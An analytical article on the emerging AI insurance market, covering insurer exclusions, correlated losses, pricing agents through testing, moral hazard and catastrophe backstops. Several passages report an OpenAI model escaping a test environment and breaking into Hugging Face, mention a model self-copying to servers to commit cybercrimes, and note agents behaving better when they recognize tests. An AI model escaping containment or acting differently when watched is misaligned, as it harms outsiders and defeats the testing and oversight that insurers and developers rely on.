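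CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites an April 23 report in The Information, a technology news outlet, that state regulators had approved over 80% of large insurers' requests. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among those insurers.

A second count gives a much lower approval rate. Insuraviews, a firm that tracks insurance filings, found that regulators had approved just over 41% of the forms filed between January 1 and April 21 and rejected under 1%, according to the Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. Many of the rest were presumably still pending. Regulators had approved about 41 out of every 42 filings they had decided. The two counts use different samples, but both suggest that regulators rarely reject filings. Their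 reasons for rejection include overly broad wording and a missing definition of generative AI.

Approval doesn't show that a regulator endorsed a form or that the insurer will use it. In some states a form counts as approved if the regulator doesn't reject it in time, and the Big “I” describes a filed form as a "back-pocket tool" that an insurer may use only for its riskiest customers, or never.

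Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors, found 4,078 state-level filing records for generative AI exclusions up to July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. A record in force means that an insurer may use the form in that state, but it doesn't show how many policies include it, if any. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) cites the second figure, but its headline refers to policies instead of records.

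There is little evidence of how widely insurers use the exclusions. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Before the forms took effect, George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would "immediately employ" them, but his company sells cover to replace what the exclusions remove. In Britain, Insurance Times quotes a view that AI exclusions are "not appearing in any meaningful way". By November 2026 the American trade press was reporting the opposite. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says insurers are writing AI out of policies faster than they write it in. Her company, DLTASKOP, wants to sell underwriters evidence for pricing AI. Some American policies probably carry the exclusions now,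 but the number is unknown.

### A thousand losses from one mistake

Many of these filings reflect a fear that one faulty model will cause losses for thousands of customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company's malfunctioning agent. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports him as saying that they could not absorb a failure at an AI supplier that causes a thousand losses at once.

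An insurer with 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $10 million loss, should expect ten losses a year, or $100 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $10 million, or about $31 million, and the insurer would have to pay more than $200 million in fewer than two years out of 1,000.

Now suppose all 1,000 customers use the same model, and a single flaw would hit every one of them. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but it comes from a 1% chance each year of losing $10 billion. The standard deviation is about $995 million. A $10 billion loss would bankrupt an insurer with $200 million set aside, because it is 50 times that amount.

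Selling more policies usually makes losses more predictable, but when the policies all depend on one model, it raises the possible bill without making losses more predictable. With 10,000 independent policies, the standard deviation falls from 31% of the expected loss to 10%. If all 10,000 depend on one model, it stays at nearly ten times the expected loss, and the possible bill rises to $100 billion.

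Real customers use several models with different safeguards, so the actual risk lies between these two extremes. But spreading the risk over a few suppliers helps less than one might hope. If the 1,000 customers are split evenly among five models that fail independently, the standard deviation is still about $445 million.

Correlation also makes a good claims record hard to interpret. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, told investors in October 2026 that there had been "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). An insurer with the 1,000 independent policies would almost never have a year without a claim, so a quiet year would be good evidence that it had overestimated the risk. If the policies all relied on one shared model, 99 years in 100 would pass without a claim even if the insurer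 had estimated the risk correctly.

Correlated losses can't fully explain the exclusions. Tom's Hardware reports that Chubb has agreed to cover some AI incidents but not those that could affect many customers simultaneously. That excludes the $10 billion year but still covers the handbag claim, whereas Verisk's broadest form excludes both. Insurers are also excluding AI because they don't know what even isolated errors cost. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re, quoted by CSIS, said in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". American lawsuits involving generative AI grew nearly elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to data from Testudo, although growth that fast is easier from a small base.

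### Silent cover and the cyber precedent

Silent AI cover was still the norm in December 2025, according to *Insuring the AI age* (Lior and Madhok, 2025), written for the broker WTW. For example, Jones Day notes that employment practices insurance may pay out when an AI hiring tool discriminates, and cyber or property insurance may pay out when an AI logistics system fails.

CSIS reproduces a table that seems to show the reverse, but the table is a poor measure of how much cover companies have lost. It sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of corporate insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. A company needs only one policy to cover a given loss, and presumably nobody would expect cover for many of the excluded combinations, with or without AI. The table also dates from October 2025, before Verisk's forms took effect.

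Silent cover is still uncertain. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CSIS reports that a review written afterwards with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised them to check how their cyber and technology policies define "user". A policy that defines a user as an employee or contractor may not cover what a rogue agent does.

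AIUC's Kvist cites disputes over cyber insurance as a precedent. Businesses argued successfully that their old policies covered cyber losses the wording didn't exclude, and insurers responded by adding exclusions. The separate cyber market has since grown to more than $15 billion in yearly premiums worldwide, according to Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI*, but it took about 20 years to mature. Kvist forecasts a $500 billion AI insurance market by 2030. If that figure refers to premiums, AI insurance would have to grow to more than 30 times the size of today's cyber market in about four years.

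AI is also harder to separate from a company's ordinary business than a distinct event like a ransomware attack, because companies give advice, send emails and make hiring decisions with or without AI. Nick Studer, head of Marsh's risk business, said on the October call that where AI is a development of an existing risk, it would be "impossible to unbundle it" from the causes of a loss. If he is right, insurers may find it hard to move AI into a separate market, and their exclusions will lead to many disputes about what caused a loss.

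### What this means for AIUC

AIUC can fairly argue that exclusions create customers for it. A company whose general policy stops covering AI has a reason to buy that cover elsewhere, and Rosanes reported in August that no admitted (state-licensed) insurer offered a replacement.

A less favorable interpretation for AIUC is that large insurers, with far more data and actuaries than it has, decided they couldn't price the risk. AIUC needs insurers' capital to pay claims, so if its backers came to share that view, it would be unable to sell coverage despite plenty of demand.

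We think this second interpretation goes too far. An exclusion shows that an insurer doesn't want to cover AI at the price of a general liability policy. It may still cover AI for more money, as McMullin expects some insurers to do. For example, Mosaic was declining to insure large language models in November 2025, when its underwriter Dennis Bertram called the outputs of AI "too much of a black box". Three months later it began selling aiSure, evidently because it thought it could price AI where somebody could check the answers. That is more encouraging for Munich Re than for a company that insures agents.

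AIUC's larger problem may be that its customers are already insured. It sells to vendors, and technology errors and omissions insurance usually covers their mistakes. This is why Testudo decided before its launch not to cover vendors, according to the Big “I”. Verisk's general liability forms don't affect errors and omissions policies, but Berkley's exclusion does. Other exclusions may too, since *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that they are spreading through these policies as well.

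AIUC itself estimated in July 2026, in a report with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover. That is alarming for insurers, but it means a vendor may already be covered at no extra charge. CFC has written AI expressly into seven existing policies, which makes that cover more certain and removes another reason to buy a separate policy. Jean Bayon de la Tour, head of cyber at the broker Howden, asks in (Re)in Asia whether customers would end up "paying for cover twice".

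### Who wants to buy

Two would-be founders looked into this demand in 2024, before AIUC launched, while spending a month on an AI insurance startup. They interviewed 20 potential customers and spoke to 15 people in the insurance industry, then described what they found in an Effective Altruism Forum post signed Flo and Rudolf. They planned to start by insuring AI tools for lawyers. Several companies that made such tools wanted a policy and would have paid at once, though at least one wanted it mostly as a formality to satisfy a contract. Others saw no need, many because they used AI only for low-stakes work or worried more about their reputation, which an insurance payout doesn't repair.

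The two had no background in insurance and stopped mainly because they found no reinsurer willing to back them. Finding one normally takes six to 24 months, and they had decided to go ahead only if they could see a way to do it in clearly less than six. They still thought the idea promising for a more patient team with better connections. AIUC has since overcome this obstacle by finding insurers, but the pair's doubts about how much customers care remain relevant. The startup founders whom Konrad interviewed at AIUC's launch in July 2025 also had mixed reactions.

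At least one survey suggests stronger demand. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries for a 2025 report. CSIS says more than 90% wanted cover for AI threats, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. But the question about price concerned extensions to existing policies, which is what CFC sells. For a firm that pays $20,000 for liability insurance, 10% more is $2,000, which is unlikely to buy a separate policy that includes an audit. The most interested respondents also tended to be heavy users of AI and firms that had already had a serious incident, so the first customers may be the most expensive to insure.

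In October 2026, brokers were urging businesses to check their policies, according to *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026). *Does AI need its own insurance market?* (Snape, 2026) reported that dedicated AI policies were gaining ground. In November, the head of CFC's American business said that brokers wanted clear answers on AI cover, according to *AI should inform underwriting decisions, not make them* (Sellers, 2026).

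Much less of this has turned into sales. Kenneally said in November that most companies had not bought AI-specific policies, and Lucas reported that most brokers' clients had not checked their cover. Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?* attributes the weak demand to a lack of losses "at scale". Demand may also be weak because companies that haven't noticed an exclusion in their policy have no reason to replace the cover they lost.

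## Whether insurers can price AI risk and make AI safer

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria named after the actuary Baruch Berliner. Five concern the losses. Losses should occur at random, often enough for the insurer to estimate their rate, and at a moderate average cost. The insurer should be able to survive the largest possible loss, and the customer shouldn't know far more about the risk than the insurer does. Two criteria concern the market. The premium must cover the insurer's costs and still be affordable, and the limit must be high enough to make the cover worth buying. The last two require the cover to be legal and compatible with public policy.

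The Geneva Association applied these criteria to generative AI in 2025. CSIS reports that the technology failed on maximum possible loss, loss frequency and information asymmetry (insurers know too little about their customers). CSIS is inconsistent about the other six criteria, describing five as "under strain" in one place and all six as "at risk" in another, but it lists the same three failures both times.

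AIUC's audits are a plausible answer to information asymmetry, which CSIS considers the most fundamental failure because insurers can't see which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether the promised controls exist. Testing might make up for some of the missing claims data. Neither audits nor testing does much to reduce the maximum possible loss, because a thousand customers who share a model could still claim in the same week.

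### Testing in place of claims

AIUC's founders accept that this work is unfinished. In their op-ed, Trout and colleagues called risk modeling for the most advanced AI systems a critical component that was still missing. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose a way to price AI agents without waiting for claims. They start from the expected loss:

expected loss = cost per failure × failures per use × number of uses

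Combining several kinds of evidence is a better way to price AI risk than relying on red teaming alone. Insurers can estimate the cost of an AI agent's mistake from similar human mistakes, since a lawsuit over bad financial advice costs much the same whoever gave the advice. Red teaming shows how bad a failure could get. Performance evaluations, which are realistic tests without an attacker, show how often the agent fails in ordinary use, and activity records show how many times it is used. The insurer then adjusts the price for the agent's safeguards, its industry and the risk of correlated losses.

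Suppose a tester puts the refund agent through 100,000 realistic conversations and finds 50 wrong refunds. If the agent has a million conversations a year and the average wrong refund costs $60, the expected loss is $30,000 a year. The sampling error is about 14%, so this is a decent estimate.

However, the invented policy's premium was for a $5 million loss that hits one company in 200 each year. If each company's AI has a million conversations a year, that is one disaster in 200 million conversations. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that, a tester would need about 600 million conversations without a disaster. Red teamers may find the flaw much sooner because they look for it, but they won't know how often customers will trigger it. Testing therefore works best for small, frequent errors, whose losses companies least need to insure.

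The agent may also change after the test. Trout and colleagues say that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months, or grows eightfold over a one-year policy. A vendor that keeps switching to the newest model could finish the year with a very different agent from the one the underwriter priced. Quarterly tests reduce this problem, and premiums that rise with use would too.

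If an agent recognizes tests and behaves better during them, more testing gives the insurer a more precise estimate that still understates the risk in real use. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, expects insurers to face less adversarial behavior from AI than from hackers, "at least where AI systems aren't scheming against their creators". This exception is a large one when pricing depends on tests. Monitoring agents in real use would catch some of the difference, but only after they have started dealing with customers.

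AIUC's index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while its index of AI use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years, even though total incidents quadrupled. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are getting more expensive. If the average incident cost five times as much, the expected loss per use would return to its 2023 level. They consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions.

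For correlated losses, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude failures of the underlying model for now, including its hallucinations. AIUC's policy for ElevenLabs, by contrast, covers financial loss from hallucinations. A buyer would want to know whether such a policy covers false statements that originate in another company's model. Trout and colleagues admit that, without proper logs, it is often impossible to tell such an error from one caused by the vendor's own settings.

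Nuclear power is the best precedent for pricing the risk of a disaster with few past examples. Insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which Trout says was the right order of magnitude, while a government report of the time estimated one per 20,000. But reactor designs change over decades, so insurers had much longer to study them than they have with AI systems.

### When insurance reduces harm

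An accurate price doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. Suppose a safeguard costs the refund agent's maker $20,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $5 million loss from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. It saves $25,000 a year in expected losses, so an uninsured company should buy it. Once the company has full insurance at a fixed premium, the safeguard saves it nothing, so it loses that incentive, a problem called moral hazard. If the insurer can verify the safeguard and takes $25,000 off the premium, the company again has a reason to buy it, but is only as careful as it would have been without insurance.

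In the model in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), insurance reduces harm only if insurers' efforts at prevention outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. This can happen only if companies were taking too little care in the first place.

The standard example is a company that can't pay for the harm it causes. If the refund agent's maker has only $1 million, bankruptcy caps its loss at that amount, and the safeguard saves it only $5,000 a year. An insurer that had to pay the full $5 million would still offer the $25,000 discount, which would make the safeguard worth buying. But the company has little reason to buy the insurance. Its premium would be at least $25,000 even with the safeguard, while having neither insurance nor the safeguard costs it an expected $10,000. The law or the company's customers would therefore have to require insurance, and AIUC relies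 on the customers.

Trout finds that insurers could do much less to reduce harm when the victims are a company's own customers, because customers can already punish an unsafe product by refusing to buy it. Insurers could do the most to reduce harm from rare accidents that cause more than $100 million of damage to outsiders. One of Trout's examples is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. The OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face seven months after the article was published.

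Most of what AIUC sells now is in the less promising category. A shop that buys a bad refund agent, for example, is a customer and can switch to another vendor. Trout lists AIUC as an affiliation, although the company did not fund the research. The finding is more credible because it is so unhelpful to AIUC's current business.

But Trout allows that insurers can vouch for a product when customers can't judge its safety themselves, an exception that fits AIUC well. Anesthesia shows how much this might achieve. Malpractice insurers and American anesthesiologists pooled confidential claims and used them to work out safer practices, and insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted them. Trout and colleagues report that deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and that many experts give the insurers' work much of the credit. Few patients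 can tell a careful anesthesiologist from a careless one, and buyers of AI agents are in a similar position. But AIUC has no comparable collection of claims to learn from.

Trout thinks the government would probably have to require insurance against catastrophes. The mandate would cover a few major developers and encourage them to form a specialized insurer, preferably a mutual. They could not use a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would depend too much on the parent to restrain it.

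AIUC replies that small policies prepare insurers for large ones. Trout and colleagues call today's market for insuring AI agents the "proving ground" for insuring the companies that build the underlying models, since both need incident data, audits and technical tests. This is partly convincing, because insurers would gain staff who can test AI systems and experience in writing the contracts. But they would learn much less about how often a frontier model escapes from its developer, because refund claims contain no data on escapes.

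### The lesson from cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more pessimistic. Their August 2025 paper, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, makes the case using lessons from cybersecurity. In a related article that Trout quotes, they argue that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that encourage companies to reduce safety risks.

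One reason for pessimism is that an insurer can save more money by hiring lawyers than by hiring safety engineers. After a data breach, cyber insurers sometimes supply lawyers who stop forensic investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because the findings could become evidence of negligence. This may reduce the insurer's bill, but the company doesn't learn how to prevent the next breach. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, a 2022 paper by Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods, examines the problem. Trout agrees that it is real and wants disclosure laws to fix it. The same could easily happen with AI agents, since engineers would need the logs of a failure to fix it, and plaintiffs would need those same logs as evidence.

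The main evidence on the other side is that cyber insurers came to agree on requiring multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password. Insurers can therefore spread a useful safeguard, but they were slow to do so. Trout and colleagues think an earlier requirement might have reduced the surge in ransomware that raised premiums in 2020 and 2021.

They also cite the loss ratios (the share of premiums paid out in claims) of large American cyber insurers. The gap between the best and worst quarters of insurers grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, which they attribute partly to better prevention. This is weak evidence, because sorting insurers by loss ratio guarantees a gap, and an insurer can reach the best quarter through luck, high prices or careful choice of customers. A survey of German businesses is more persuasive. It found that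 insured firms' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, against 250% across the economy, though the insured firms may have been more careful to begin with.

An equivalent of multi-factor authentication for agents would have to be easy to verify and remain useful when the model changes. One candidate is the "rule of two", which lets an agent do at most two of the following:

- read input from people it has no reason to trust
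- see private data
- communicate externally or make important changes

An insurer could check this from the agent's permissions. But the refund agent needs all three, because it reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and pays out money. To comply, its maker would have to give one of those jobs to a person or a separate system, which would make the agent less useful. Only a large discount would make up for that.

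### Who chooses the certifier

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argues in AI Frontiers that developers who choose and pay their certifiers will reward leniency. Zeltser has the same worry about AIUC's audits. Weil is criticizing proposals such as the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026 under which frontier developers would hire government-licensed auditors. The government could revoke the licenses of lax auditors, but it lacks the expertise to identify them.

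Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to test their products, yet its mark is still respected. Weil argues that this is because the people who buy an electrical appliance are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want honest tests. A frontier model, by contrast, can harm people who never bought it, for example by attacking their networks. On this reasoning, AIUC's certification should be less likely to be lenient than certification of a frontier developer, because shops that rely on it would suffer if their refund agents worked badly, though they would still have to find out that the certificate was at fault.

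Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance instead. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. Insurers would judge the technology, with their own money at stake. A major change, such as a new frontier training run, would trigger a fresh assessment.

However, insurers can misjudge risks even when their own money is at stake. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, describes how insurers guaranteed complex mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis without understanding them. The guarantees made the securities more attractive to investors, and the insurers lost heavily. Requiring AI developers to buy cover before insurers know how to assess them could repeat this mistake.

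Weil also accepts that insurance premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks. Suppose an insurer with $1 billion covers a developer whose model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year. But the insurer can't lose more than its $1 billion, so its expected loss is $1 million a year, and competition will push the premium toward that amount.

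Trout is more optimistic than Weil about catastrophes, partly because Trout's article counts a $500 million accident as one, and insurers could pay for that. Neither thinks private insurers could pay for a pandemic.

### From $50 million to $25 billion

Even a $500 million accident would far exceed the limits of today's specialist AI policies, which CSIS puts at $25 million to $50 million per customer at most. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, equal to thirty $50 million policies, and is paying it from its own balance sheet. AIUC's target of $25 billion of cover for model developers would take 500 such policies. However, AIUC's current customers should need much less cover than a frontier developer.

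Trout and colleagues say that coverage limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 for companies that build or use AI agents. A company would get such a limit by stacking policies from many insurers, each of which pays once the layer beneath it runs out. Raising the limit from $50 million in mid-2026 to even $1 billion by the end of 2030 would mean nearly doubling it every year.

They say this depends on insurers sharing incident data, agreeing on standard wording and modeling large correlated losses together. They expect insurers to compete by default, since a company with private loss data can price risks that its rivals can't. Major cyber insurers didn't form a partnership to share data until 2021, decades after the first cyber policies. The 2030 date is therefore better read as a goal than a forecast.

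The research group GovAI hosts *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, but the report is largely AIUC's work. Its lead author, Trout, and co-authors Kvist, Dattani and Tom Fehring are all from AIUC. Other co-authors come from OpenAI, Anthropic, the insurer QBE and the broker Aon. QBE and Aon could profit from a bigger market. Apart from Trout, the authors don't necessarily endorse every claim. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that some people in the industry question whether the warnings in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* are overstated, given AIUC's commercial interest.

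### Losses beyond private insurance

Trout and colleagues think private insurers could manage catastrophes up to the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain. Beyond that they favor a layered system like the one the Price-Anderson Act created for nuclear accidents. Insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, reactor operators together cover about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. Every operator may have to contribute after an accident at any reactor, so each has a reason to care about the others' safety.

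For AI, a mutual owned by the frontier developers could provide the industry's layer. Investors might add some money through catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but lose value if a specified disaster happens. But there are few developers to share the cost. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the enterprise market for models. Trout warns that a large enough catastrophe, or a collapse in investor confidence, could leave AI companies unable to pay what they owe. They would probably then struggle to contribute billions more.

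CSIS also wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop, to be introduced in stages. A public guarantee can create moral hazard, because companies take less care if they expect a bailout. Trout and colleagues reply that the government would have to help after a catastrophe anyway, so insurers and developers should pay first.

Frontpage reproduces a similar argument from a 2025 thread about AIUC's founding essay on Hacker News, a technology forum. A user called janalsncm objected that nobody can estimate the damage from superintelligence or its probability, and that no payout can make up for extinction. Another user, brdd, who had posted the essay, replied that somebody always carries the risk, and proposed that private markets price and carry at least the first $10 billion before the government steps in. brdd agreed that insurance can't cover existential losses, but argued that audits which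 prevent smaller catastrophes would also prevent some existential ones.

Another user, Animats, pointed out that companies insure only against damages they might have to pay, so the plan depends on large class actions. janalsncm accepted that insurance could work for hallucinations and self-driving accidents, but said that governments ban bioweapons research outright instead of letting the market price it. That is a strong objection to relying on insurance for the worst risks, because an insurer whose liability stops at $10 billion loses the same amount whether a disaster does $10 billion or $10 trillion of damage. It therefore has no financial reason to spend more on preventing the larger disaster.
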